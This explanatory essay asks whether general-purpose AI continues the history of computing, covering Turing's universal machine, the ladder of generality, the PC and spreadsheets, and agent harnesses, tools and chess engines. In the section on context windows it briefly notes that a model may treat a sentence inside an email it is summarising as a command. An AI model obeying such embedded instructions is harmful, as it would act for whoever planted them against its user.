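# Does general-purpose AI resemble earlier advances in computing, and how much of its generality comes from its tools?

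## What makes a computer, a language model or an agent general-purpose

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that people can use for many different tasks without building a new system for each one. Most of it today runs on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. A language model takes text, and often images, as input and produces text. Products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, combine a model with software that lets it search the web, run code, or work with programs that long predate language models.

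Writers on computing disagree about how new AI's generality is. The electronic computer was already a general-purpose machine in the 1940s, and economists also call steam power and electricity general-purpose. Part of the disagreement arises because the term covers three different properties, and having one does not guarantee the others. A machine is universal in principle if it could carry out any computation, given the right program. A system has breadth in practice if it does many tasks reliably with little extra work for each. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through a whole economy and sets off further inventions.

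### Universality in principle

Many early computing machines had to be physically rearranged for each new job. Setting up the differential analyser, a mechanical equation-solver that Vannevar Bush built in 1931, took a skilled mechanic with a lead hammer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. On Colossus, the electronic machine that British codebreakers used from 1944, an operator had to change the wiring with plugs and switches. Even with rewiring, Colossus could do only a narrow range of jobs, because its engineers had designed it for one codebreaking task.

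In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing had described, on paper, a machine without this limit. A finite table of rules determines everything each of his machines does, including which symbol it writes and where it moves next. Turing showed that one machine, the universal machine, could have a table complex enough to let it read any other machine's table and do what that machine would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* puts this in modern terms, describing each table as a program and the universal machine as the computer that runs it.

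Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) explains how an electronic computer achieves this. A store holds both the data and the instructions, an executive unit carries out single operations, and a control makes sure the instructions are carried out in the right order. Each instruction is a number. In Turing's example, 6809430217 means "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and put the result back in 4302", with the final 17 standing for that operation. The same hardware can do a different job when the numbers in the store are changed. Turing concluded that, speed aside, new computing processes don't require new machines, because one digital computer can do them all, "suitably programmed for each case".

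Even a universal machine cannot solve every problem. Turing also proved that no machine can decide, for every mathematical proposition, whether a proof of it exists. For everyday purposes, the words "suitably programmed" matter more. Universality guarantees that a program for any computable task can exist, but someone still has to write it, and that is most of the work. Turing recognised this in 1946, when he wrote that "every known process has got to be translated into instruction table form".

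Computing pioneers disagreed about whether storing the program in memory was an advance in principle or in convenience. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) reports that the historian Doron Swade asked colleagues and pioneers why it had mattered so much, and each gave a different answer. J. Presper Eckert, who designed the American computer ENIAC with John Mauchly, had given a practical reason in 1946. Operators set up ENIAC with cables and switches, but its successor would have "no cords, no plugs, and few switches", and so would take less time to set up. Eckert's argument was about the effort of switching a machine between tasks, which the concept of universality does not take into account.

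### Breadth in practice

A laptop with no software is a universal computer, but it can do almost nothing. Breadth in practice is the range of tasks that a system can complete as it stands. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define it without using the notion of intelligence, which they consider too unstable to measure. They start with a set of tasks and a probability distribution that sets how much each task counts. The model gets a score between 0 and 1 on every task, and its generality is its expected score, which is the average weighted by those probabilities. If three tasks are equally likely and the model scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, its generality is 0.7.

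The result depends heavily on the distribution. The same systems would rank differently on a mix rich in office paperwork than on one rich in household repairs, and nobody knows the true mix of the world's tasks. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore also measure how widely a system's successes are spread along a scale of difficulty, and use the inverse of that spread as a direct measure of generality. By this measure, a general system succeeds on tasks up to some level of difficulty, beyond which its success rate drops sharply.

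This second measure should not be used alone, because it can give a more capable system a lower score. By the formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder scores about 1.2, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 scores about 0.43.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares two schemes for classifying systems by how general they are. Morris and colleagues (2023) divide systems into narrow and general, and separately rate how well they perform compared with people. A system that predicts protein structures counts as narrow, while general systems can do things like learn new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that breadth is a matter of degree and propose five levels. The EU's AI Act uses a single threshold. As the European Commission quotes it, the Act reserves the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that is "capable of competently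 performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that developers can build into a variety of applications.

None of these definitions includes the work people did to get the system to perform each task. This is a serious gap, because a firm with a thousand programmers can make ordinary computers do many things well. People find it striking that language models can often take on a new task from instructions or a few examples in the input, with no further training, which researchers call in-context learning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also focus on effort in their "ladder of generality", a picture of computing history in which each step reduces the effort needed to make a computer do a new task.

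### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its standard meaning in 1995. A technology qualifies if people use it across the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The steam engine and the electric motor are the usual examples. An ordinary invention raises productivity growth while it spreads, and the effect fades once the market is full. General-purpose technologies matter to economists because they keep improving and prompting new uses, which raises productivity growth again.

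In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) apply the criteria to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and find "suggestive evidence" that it qualifies. Their evidence of adoption comes from surveys of firms and workers, whose results vary widely depending on who was asked and what counted as use. Their evidence of improvement is firmer. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Hardware also got cheaper. A $349 graphics processor performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had reached a similarly hedged conclusion from early evidence.

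Even firm evidence on this point would be little help in judging how broad any particular model is. A technology can be used throughout the economy in the form of thousands of specialised devices. Steam engines do no computing, for example, and a given electric motor may only ever turn one fan.

As Baily and colleagues apply the criteria, good software around a model is also evidence of the model's importance. Economists use the term "complementary inventions" for the new products, skills and ways of organising work that a technology needs before it brings economic benefits. Baily and colleagues include the ChatGPT interface, coding assistants and agents in their list of knock-on inventions. A reader who thinks that the software accounts for most of what these systems can do could cite the same list as evidence.

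### Models, tools and harnesses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". The model is a mathematical function that takes a finite sequence of tokens and gives each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the text is complete. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, which do not change during ordinary use.

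A language model by itself only produces text. It cannot look up today's train times, and it keeps nothing from one run to the next unless someone puts it back into the input. For this reason, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a model alone is not an agent. It lacks at least a memory that lasts between runs and a means of acting.

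A model acts through tools, which are outside programs or services it can use, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a database. Programs usually reach such services through an API (application programming interface), a documented way for one program to request something from another. The documentation lists the requests the service accepts, the fields each request must contain and the form of the answer. A weather app on a phone, for example, typically gets its forecasts through the API of a forecasting service.

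The harness is all the software around a model that turns its output into actions, including prompts, tools, memory and the control loop. Many authors call it a scaffold. An agent is a model and a harness running in a loop, in which the model chooses actions and receives their results. Liu writes this as "agent = model + harness."

Gertler and colleagues draw the boundary more tightly, leaving out the environment that the agent works on. A railway's timetable database would be outside the harness, and only the connection to it would be inside. They also concede that the line between harness and model is blurred, because developers train models further with particular harnesses. Recital 97 of the AI Act calls for a clear separation between general-purpose models and AI systems, for legal certainty. The Act then attributes the generality to the model, which is already a position on where the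 generality comes from.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a person in Leeds asks an assistant to find a train that reaches York before ten on Friday and add it to a calendar. The following example uses invented names and times to show the loop that Liu describes.

The harness first assembles the model's input: some standing instructions, today's date, the request, and a description of each available tool with the fields it needs. The model's output is a line of structured text:

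`{"name": "find_trains", "from": "Leeds", "to": "York", "date": "2026-12-11", "arrive_by": "10:00"}`

Nothing has happened yet outside the model. The harness recognises the pattern, checks that its rules allow this tool, and sends a matching request to the railway's timetable API. The timetable service searches its database and returns:

`{"trains": [{"departs": "08:45", "arrives": "09:10"}, {"departs": "09:15", "arrives": "09:40"}]}`

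The harness appends this answer to the earlier input and runs the model again on the whole text. Now the output is a different call:

`{"name": "add_event", "title": "Train to York", "start": "2026-12-11 09:15", "end": "2026-12-11 09:40"}`

This call would change the person's calendar, so a carefully designed harness pauses for approval. Once the person agrees, the harness sends the request to the calendar's API, which creates the entry and returns a confirmation. The harness appends the confirmation and runs the model a third time. The output is a sentence about the 9:15 train and contains no call, so the harness displays it and ends the loop.

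Gertler and colleagues divide a harness into eight components, and even this small errand can use all of them. Orchestration determines the order of steps and when to stop. The context and memory component carries the timetable answer into the next run, and the tool interfaces turn lines of text into requests. Operational knowledge might include a standing instruction to prefer direct trains. The permission model requires approval for the calendar entry, while sandboxing keeps the agent away from the person's other files. Verification could check that the entry matches a train returned by the timetable, and the runtime tries again if the railway's server does not respond. Gertler and colleagues separate permissions from sandboxing because either can fail while the other works. For example, an agent inside an intact sandbox could still delete the wrong appointment.

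Liu reduces the whole list to one job, which is to give the model the context it needs at every step and nothing misleading. That fits the timetable answer well but the approval step less well, because approval is meant to limit what the agent does.

Much of what the errand relies on is older than language models. Railways and calendar companies built their databases and APIs for websites and phone apps, and the internet protocols that carry the requests are even older. A programmer in 2015 could have written a short script that sent the same two requests. The newer parts are the model, the loop that runs it, and the tool descriptions that developers write for models, often in a shared format called the Model Context Protocol.

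But the script would have handled only this errand. If the person also wanted a reminder to pack the night before, the programmer would have had to change the code, whereas the model can produce the extra calendar call from the longer request. Without the timetable service, though, the model could only have guessed at Friday's trains.

The first question about general-purpose AI is whether getting a computer to do a new task by describing it in a sentence continues the development from plugs and switches to stored programs, or is something different in kind. The second is how much of the resulting breadth comes from the model and how much from the harness and the services that people had already built, given that the same model can score very differently in different harnesses.

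## The case that AI continues the history of general-purpose computing

On the continuity view, describing a task to a language model is the latest way of telling a computer what to do, after plugs, punched tape and stored programs. People who hold this view can accept that the change is large. They argue that earlier changes were large in the same way, so the history of computing is a reasonable guide to AI's future.

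### The ladder of generality

The most developed version of this view is the ladder of generality, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use in *AI as Normal Technology* to describe progress in AI methods. Each rung reduces the work a programmer must do for a new task, so the same effort can cover more tasks. Each rung also depends on the ones below it, as a language model is a program running on a stored-program computer. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the reduction in work only for machine learning, but the history of the other methods shows what work each one removed.

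General-purpose computing developed from special-purpose hardware, where a very different job needed a different machine. An early example is Herman Hollerith's electrical tabulating machine, which counted punched cards for the 1890 US census.

Programmable computers removed the need to build a new machine for each job. The Harvard Mark I, which went into service in 1944, read its instructions from punched paper tape, so a new calculation needed only a new tape. Charles Babbage had designed such a machine, the Analytical Engine, in the previous century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would have followed instructions on punched cards and could have chosen between actions based on its earlier results.

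Stored-program computers removed the physical work of changing tapes and cables. They could also run programs that translated other programs, which made programming languages practical. But programmers still had to work out the rules for every task. To filter spam, for instance, someone had to list suspicious phrases, decide how much each counted, and revise the list whenever spammers changed their wording.

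With machine learning, the programmer collects training examples instead of devising the logic. In 1999 Harris Drucker, Donghui Wu and Vladimir Vapnik published a spam filter that learned from emails people had labelled. The researchers still had to choose how to represent an email to the program, for example by which words it contained.

Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, removed most of that choice. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and it learned directly from the pixels which patterns distinguish a thousand kinds of object. These networks reduced the design work but required more labelling, because they needed very large sets of examples.

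Pretrained models need far fewer labelled examples. Developers train one network on a large body of general material, then adapt it to a particular task. A few hundred labelled emails might be enough for a spam filter. The last step is instruction tuning, which trains the model further on instructions and good responses to them. The user can then write "mark anything that looks like spam", and nobody has to collect examples or train a model for that task.

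*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* places the important break at pretrained models, which turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology that people configure for specific uses. AI can still continue the history of general-purpose computing even if this step was much more important than the others.

The ladder measures effort per task. Total effort can go up, because someone has to build the general system first. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialised program takes 100 days of work per task, while a general system takes 10,000 days to build and then one day per task. For n tasks, the totals are 100n and 10,000 + n days, so the general system takes less work overall once there are at least 102 tasks. This is why a company with millions of customers would pay for an expensive general model when a firm with three tasks would not.

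Hardware has partly moved in the opposite direction, towards specialisation. Neural networks run best on graphics processors and on chips designed for their arithmetic, both of which are less versatile than ordinary processors. General-purpose AI therefore relies on more specialised machines than earlier general-purpose computing did.

### Why higher rungs leave applications to build

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the effort needed for a new task has fallen towards zero in some areas. Language models have made a translation application almost trivial to build. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. If the ladder extended upwards until no new task took any effort, a system at the top would do everything as delivered, and nobody would need to build applications.

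Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower progress where errors have serious consequences and simulation is difficult. Self-driving cars, like AlphaZero, improved through a feedback loop, in which better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. AlphaZero's loop took a few hours, but the cars' took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Narayanan and Kapoor see a milder form of the same problem in agents that book travel or deal with customers. Mistakes there are far less serious than a crash, but still serious enough that an agent cannot simply learn by trial and error on real customers.

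Organisations also know many things they never write down. A model cannot learn these from text, so each sector, and sometimes each firm, needs its own period of trial and error. Privacy concerns limit how much of the resulting knowledge firms will share with AI companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last reason is that products built on general models still need a lot of hand-written code. Social media companies use general machine-learning models to recommend posts, but the business logic, the pages users see and the other components can take about a million lines. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to answer a common reading of the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. They accept the lesson for AI methods but say it has never been close to true for products.

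Later evidence has weakened this last reason. In a later note, Narayanan writes that at many companies AI now produces nearly all the code. That is a large saving of programmer effort, which is what the ladder measures, and it came in hand-coding, the 2025 essay's example of work that remained. Narayanan replies that the predicted consequences have not followed. Companies still need software engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the essential, hard-to-formalise work between tasks. The argument no longer depends on people writing the code, only on their deciding what to build and checking the result.

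Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the most recent statement of this outlook, and a broader one, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. Their title refers to a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies score high on potential and low on obstacles, while defenders of existing institutions do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both seriously.

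Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Someone who expects superintelligence may predict rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but think the sceptic should also ask how to make them faster. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

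The claim about bottlenecks is separate from the claim about computing history, though the same people tend to believe both. A drug trial takes just as long whether the drug came from a chemist, a conventional program or a system unlike any earlier computer. Slow effects on society would therefore be weak evidence that AI continues the history of computing.

### How the personal computer became useful for so many things

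The personal computer is the best-documented case of a universal machine whose range of practical uses grew later. The Apple II went on sale in 1977. Apart from its small memory, it was as universal as any computer, and it came with the programming language BASIC built in. Owners could write their own programs or copy them line by line from magazines. Hobbyists enjoyed this, but offices had little reason to buy an Apple II.

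VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, gave offices a reason to buy them in 1979. Dan Bricklin had the idea as a student at Harvard Business School, while watching a professor work through a financial table on a blackboard. When one figure changed, the professor had to erase and recalculate every entry that depended on it. Bricklin designed an electronic version, and Bob Frankston wrote the program.

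VisiCalc displayed a grid of cells, each of which could hold a label, a number or a formula that referred to other cells. If one cell held a price of 10, another a quantity of 50, and a third a formula that multiplied them, the third cell showed 500. When the user changed the price to 12, the total changed to 600, and every cell that depended on it changed too. People bought Apple IIs to run VisiCalc, although the program did not expand what the machine could do in principle.

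The spreadsheet also reduced programming effort, much as a rung of the ladder does. An accountant who filled in formulas was writing a small program without learning BASIC. The ladder has no separate rungs for spreadsheets, programming languages or operating systems, though all of them made new tasks easier. It includes only a few large changes in method and leaves out a great deal of progress between them.

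In the late 1970s, a program for the Apple II would not run on Tandy's TRS-80 or Commodore's PET unless somebody rewrote it. IBM launched the IBM PC in August 1981, and it gradually became a common platform for software firms. IBM built it quickly from other companies' parts, including an Intel processor, and obtained its operating system from Microsoft. The company also published detailed technical information, which helped other firms make software and add-on cards.

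This openness made it possible to copy the PC. Microsoft had kept the right to license its operating system to other manufacturers. The remaining obstacle was the BIOS, IBM's built-in code that connected software to the hardware. Compaq's engineers wrote a new BIOS that behaved the same way without copying IBM's code, and in 1983 the company began selling a portable computer that ran IBM PC software. Other manufacturers followed, and a software firm could now write one version of a program for all of their computers.

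Sales of Lotus 1-2-3 showed how much such a market was worth. Lotus wrote the program specifically for the IBM PC and released it in January 1983. It combined a fast spreadsheet with charts and simple database functions. The company's sales reached about $53 million that year, and 1-2-3 soon displaced VisiCalc. Word processors such as WordPerfect, databases such as dBase, and accounting packages let people use the PC for other kinds of work. The developers of each program had studied a particular job and worked out what software for it should do.

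Packaged software saved effort by letting many customers use one program, whereas the ladder made each program easier to write. Writing a payroll package in 1984 was not much easier than writing payroll software for one employer, but thousands of employers could then use the result. Pretraining saves effort in both ways, because one developer does the expensive work for everybody and each user's new task also becomes easier.

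Hardware improved as well as software. The cheapest IBM PC in 1981 had 16 kilobytes of memory, and Lotus 1-2-3 needed many times that. But with enough memory, the same PC could be used for typing or bookkeeping, depending on which disk its owner put in. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a general method still needs applications. It is less useful as a direct analogy for language models, because a model can translate, summarise and write code without any applications, while a PC without them did very little.

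### Language models as computers and operating systems

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared earlier neural networks to special-purpose computers, each designed for one task, and OpenAI's GPT models to a general-purpose computer that users reprogram in natural language. In his comparison, the prompt is the program, and the model runs it by continuing the text.

AI models closely resemble general-purpose computers in one respect. The numbers inside a model stay fixed during ordinary use, as a computer's circuits do, and changing the input changes the task. Turing's universal machine works the same way, because it can do another machine's job by reading that machine's table of instructions.

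A model alone lacks the unlimited memory that Turing's universal machine requires, because it reads a limited amount of text at a time. In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed that a Google language model could simulate a universal Turing machine, without further training, when a simple loop let it read and write an external memory. By this standard the general-purpose computer is the model together with its memory and loop. A processor also needs memory before it can run anything, so this result supports Karpathy's comparison, although part of the system's universality comes from the software around the model.

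The comparison is weakest on precision. In *Is AI the next layer of abstraction?*, Seemann (2026) discusses a claim he often encounters, that programmers moved from machine instructions to procedures, then to objects, and now to ordinary words. He quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1972 that the purpose of abstraction is "to create a new semantic level in which one can be absolutely precise". Earlier layers mostly met this requirement, although Seemann notes exceptions such as C, which leaves some behaviour unspecified. English prompts do not meet it, since two runs of the same prompt can produce different programs that are both reasonable readings of the request.

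In daily work, programmers rarely read the machine code a compiler produces, because they can rely on the compiler to preserve the meaning of what they wrote. They have much more reason to read the code a model produces. But precision is not part of Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a rung, and some programs lacked it long before language models. Nobody could state exactly what the 1999 spam filter would do with every possible email. Seemann's point is therefore a much stronger objection to calling English a programming language in the old sense than to the ladder.

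In June 2025 Karpathy extended the comparison in a talk called *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He described language models as a new kind of operating system, at a stage roughly like that of computing in the 1960s. In his account, the model acts as the processor and its context window (the text it can take in at once) acts as working memory. The model coordinates processing and memory to solve problems. Some companies sell closed models, as Microsoft and Apple sell closed operating systems, while open models resemble Linux. Applications run on top of the models and let users switch between them. He compared typing into a chatbot to typing commands at a terminal before graphical interfaces existed.

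A model's context window is fairly similar to a computer's memory. It is limited, and its contents disappear after a session unless the harness saves them. But a processor fetches exactly the item stored at a given address, whereas a model takes in the whole text at once and can miss a detail in a long document. A model also receives instructions and data in the same form, so it may treat a sentence in an email it is summarising as a command. In this respect it resembles early stored-program computers, which also mixed instructions and data. In the 1960s, designers added ways to protect one program's memory from another.

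Calling the model an operating system is less convincing. An operating system schedules programs, allocates memory, controls access to files and devices, and recovers from faults. In an agent, the harness does most of those jobs. In the errand to York, for example, the model chose the requests and the harness managed everything around them. The model is closer to the processor in Karpathy's scheme, and the harness to the operating system.

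Switching between AI models is also easier than switching between operating systems was. A firm that wanted to move a 1980s program from the IBM PC to the Macintosh had to rewrite much of it. A coding application can offer several companies' models in a menu because they all accept text. But a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another, whereas Lotus 1-2-3 did the same calculations on every good IBM PC clone.

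The comparison with the 1960s rests mainly on cost. Computers were then so expensive that many users shared one through terminals, which was called time-sharing, and people now reach large models in remote data centres in a similar way. Karpathy said that the personal computing revolution for language models had not yet happened, though small models could already run on personal machines. He also pointed out that governments and big companies were the first to use computers, whereas language models reached ordinary consumers almost immediately. The comparison therefore fits how people connect to the machines much better than it fits who uses them or how quickly they spread.

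### From general tools to single-purpose products

If the comparison with the 1960s holds, AI's graphical interfaces and packaged applications are still to come. In *Looking for AI use-cases* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans gives a reason to expect them, which is that a general tool is useful to people who can connect it to their own work. His example is the spreadsheet program VisiCalc. An accountant who saw it in 1979 could tell at once how much work it would save, while a lawyer might have been just as impressed but had no use for it.

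In *Unbundling AI* (2023), Evans had asked whether chatbots would remain a general interface or companies would build single-purpose products for their different uses. Spreadsheets are a precedent for such a split. People used Excel to keep customer lists, plan projects and track stock, and software firms then turned many of those uses into separate products. An empty prompt box, like an empty spreadsheet, gives the user little idea of what to do with it. A dedicated product contains somebody's knowledge of the job, such as which details to request, which options to show and which mistakes to prevent.

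Some evidence supports Evans. Narayanan writes that many people expected companies to make their own software and drop their vendors once AI could write nearly all code. This has not happened on the scale they expected. A company that buys payroll software is also paying someone else to follow the tax rules and answer for errors, and it would still need that if AI wrote the code.

Still, a legal assistant and a coding assistant may both run on the same model, and an ordinary chatbot may do much of the work of either. Many single-purpose products would show that people prefer specialised tools, but the model underneath could still be general. Evans's argument is also somewhat weaker if a model can ask a good series of questions or build a suitable form when the user needs one, because it could then provide some of the guidance that a dedicated product does.

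### Tasks that nobody programmed

The main objection to the continuity view is that a computer needs a program for each task, while a model can take on a task that nobody programmed. An IBM PC could not keep accounts until someone wrote accounting software. A language model can turn a tenancy agreement into a checklist in Welsh even if no developer planned for that request. The AI researcher Richard Ngo draws a similar contrast between computers and systems that generalise.

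*The long future of artificial intelligence* argues that conventional programs all rest on the ability to emulate Turing machines efficiently, whereas deep neural networks are a fundamentally different kind of tool. This is hard to defend as a claim about what machines can compute, because neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, but it is much stronger as a claim about how people get a machine to do something. A programmer writes a conventional program step by step and can usually explain what each part is for. A neural network's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers that no one chooses individually.

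Defenders of continuity can reply that each earlier advance also removed something that had looked essential to programming. By 1999 a spam filter could use rules that no person had written, although people had still collected examples for that task. Instruction-tuned models remove the need for those examples. On this view, the Welsh checklist reflects a further, large reduction in the same kind of effort.

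The reply shows that language models fit on the ladder, but not that the latest step will have ordinary consequences, because the definition counts any reduction in effort as a rung, whatever its size. To argue that the consequences will be ordinary, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the historical record. After programmable computers appeared, some researchers thought that machines with general intelligence were close. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field of AI its name, hoped for significant progress from a "2-month, 10-man" effort. Several rungs later, people were still building applications. This record is a good reason to distrust claims that only one step remains, but it contains only a handful of steps, and none of the earlier ones let users describe a new task in their own words.

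Narayanan and Kapoor also question how many tasks are really new to a model. They wrote in 2025 that in-context learning worked only for a limited set of tasks, citing a 2023 paper by Changmao Li and Jeffrey Flanigan. Li and Flanigan found that models did better on test tasks released before the models' training data was collected than on later ones, which suggests that the models had already seen examples of the older tasks. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about what current ones can do. Still, the objection to comparing models with personal computers depends on how many tasks are really new. If most apparently new requests closely resemble something in the training data, a model is more like a very large library of packaged software, and the comparison becomes stronger.

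## The case that the generality comes from software and services around the model

Agents also use packaged software, which can explain their range more directly. On this view, an agent can do many things mainly because people spent decades building search engines, databases, payment systems and chess programs, and developers then connected a model to them. Each new connection lets the agent do new tasks without any change to the model, and removing the connection takes those tasks away. The model still has to read the request and produce the right calls, but the tools carry out most of each task.

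### What each kind of tool contributes

A search engine gives a model access to facts that postdate its training. If training finished in June, the training data cannot include the winner of a November election, but a search engine can find the result on pages that journalists and officials wrote. The model must still identify that the question needs recent information, write a query, select which results to trust, and reconcile them when they disagree. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor compared this process to shopping, in which a person looks at a few products, learns from the reviews which features matter, and then widens or narrows the search. They thought that o3, an OpenAI model trained to use tools while reasoning, did this fairly well.

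A code interpreter supplies exact calculation. For about two years, people mocked language models for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Models read tokens rather than letters, which makes letters hard to count, but the code `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3 every time. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, a 2026 essay from the newsletter Joining Dots, uses this case to argue that harnesses compensate for models' weaknesses by sending counting to code, arithmetic to a calculator and current events to search. The essay's claim that models never learned to count is too strong, because from 2024 models trained to reason at length could often get the answer without code by spelling the word out first.

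The model still has to turn the question into the right calculation. Suppose someone asks how much £1,000 will grow to in 30 years at 5% interest, compounded monthly. The answer is £4,467.74. If the model writes code that compounds the interest yearly, the interpreter will run the code correctly but return the wrong answer, £4,321.94.

An API lets an agent act in other people's systems. When an agent refunds a customer, the payment company's software finds the original transaction, moves the money, updates the records and blocks a second refund. Payment companies built this software for shop staff and ordinary websites. The model has to find the right order, work out whether the shop's policy allows a refund, and enter the correct amount.

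Existing software can also supply a whole skill, such as editing video or planning delivery routes. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues described in 2024, combined a small language model trained on geometry with a conventional program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. The model suggested extra points and lines to add to the diagram, and the program worked out what followed. The program alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems, and the two together solved 25.

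### Chess with and without an engine

Narayanan and Kapoor used chess to show how much an agent can gain from using other software. They imagined a future system with the same design as o3 but much greater competence. It would play superhuman chess by downloading and running a chess engine, even though language models themselves were mediocre players at best.

The agent installs Stockfish, a free chess engine, and sends it the position in a standard one-line notation, along with a time limit. Stockfish searches through possible continuations and returns a line such as `bestmove g1f3`. The agent plays that move, waits for the opponent's reply, updates the position and repeats. The model needs to record the position correctly, but it doesn't need to work out why a move is good. A programmer could write the same loop in a few dozen lines of code.

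Without an engine, models play chess much better than they did in 2025. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had each model play 32 games against engines of eight different strengths and estimated its rating on the scale of Lichess, a chess website. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071, while the median grandmaster's rating is 2730. Under the standard Elo formula, the median grandmaster could expect to score about 95% of the available points against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

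A public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, rates newer models, including Gemini 4 Carbon (2243), GPT-6 Astra (1996) and Claude Fable 5.2 (1867), all released in autumn 2026. Gemini's rating is based on only 13 games, with a 95% confidence interval of 2038 to 2449. The site roughly converts 2243 to an over-the-board rating of about 2132, the level of a strong club player. The leaderboard also rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 1587, almost 500 points below the estimate by Bhaskar and colleagues. The two projects used different prompts, opponents and Lichess scales, so their ratings are only approximate.

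This is still a large improvement. *ChessArena* (2026) describes more than 800 games by 13 earlier models, and none of the models beat a program that plays like a human amateur. Results on newly generated puzzles were also modest until recently. When Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) came out in December 2025, no frontier model solved 40% of its puzzles. The best two of five human players solved 75% of a sample.

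Chess strength does not closely follow a model's general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model, has a leaderboard rating of 1643, above GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the older model predicts the next move without reasoning in words. Consistency is a bigger problem for current models. Bhaskar and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided a serious mistake in 89% of 1,000 positions from human games. If mistakes were independent, a player with that success rate would have less than a 1% chance of playing 40 moves without a serious mistake.

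The chess engine Stockfish is far stronger than the best general-purpose models. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* gives its rating as 3652 in April 2026, on a list for computer programs whose ratings are not comparable with those on Lichess. No human has been able to compete with the best engines for well over a decade. "Mediocre" is no longer a fair description of the best models, but Narayanan and Kapoor's example still works, because downloading an engine takes an agent built on one of these models from strong club player to superhuman.

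Bhaskar and colleagues also tested a system with chess expertise built in. They connected a small language model to the internal layers of Leela, a neural network that plays chess at a nearly superhuman level. An early version reached a rating of 1782. When they replaced the chess network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the rating fell to 514, the same as for a model that had lost all 32 of its games, so the chess skill clearly came from the network. But the rating also fell to 514 when they kept the network and skipped the training that taught the language model to interpret it. A large model would probably lose less without the network, since the best ones already play reasonable chess on their own.

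### How developers connected models to tools

In December 2021, Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI presented WebGPT, an early language model that used a tool made for people. They gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote. They trained the model partly on examples of people using the same browser. On questions from Reddit, human judges preferred the model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

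In October 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, whose name combines reasoning and acting. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the model writes a thought about what to do next before each action. The loop is otherwise the same as the one in the errand to York. After an unexpected result, the model can change the plan in its next thought. Most agents still use some form of this loop.

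Toolformer, which Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta published in February 2023, trained a language model to use tools without a human demonstrating each call. The model inserted possible requests to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. The researchers kept the requests whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on them.

Early developers often described tools in plain words in the prompt and relied on the model to format each request correctly. Zhu and colleagues call this approach fragile. Structured function calls were more reliable because the developer specified each tool's fields in advance and software could check the model's requests against them. But every application still needed its own connection to every service, so ten applications and a hundred services would need 1,000 connectors.

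The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, reduces this duplication. Each application and each service implements the protocol once, so the same example needs 110 implementations. The application that contains the model, called the host, runs a small component called a client for each service. Each client connects to a program called a server.

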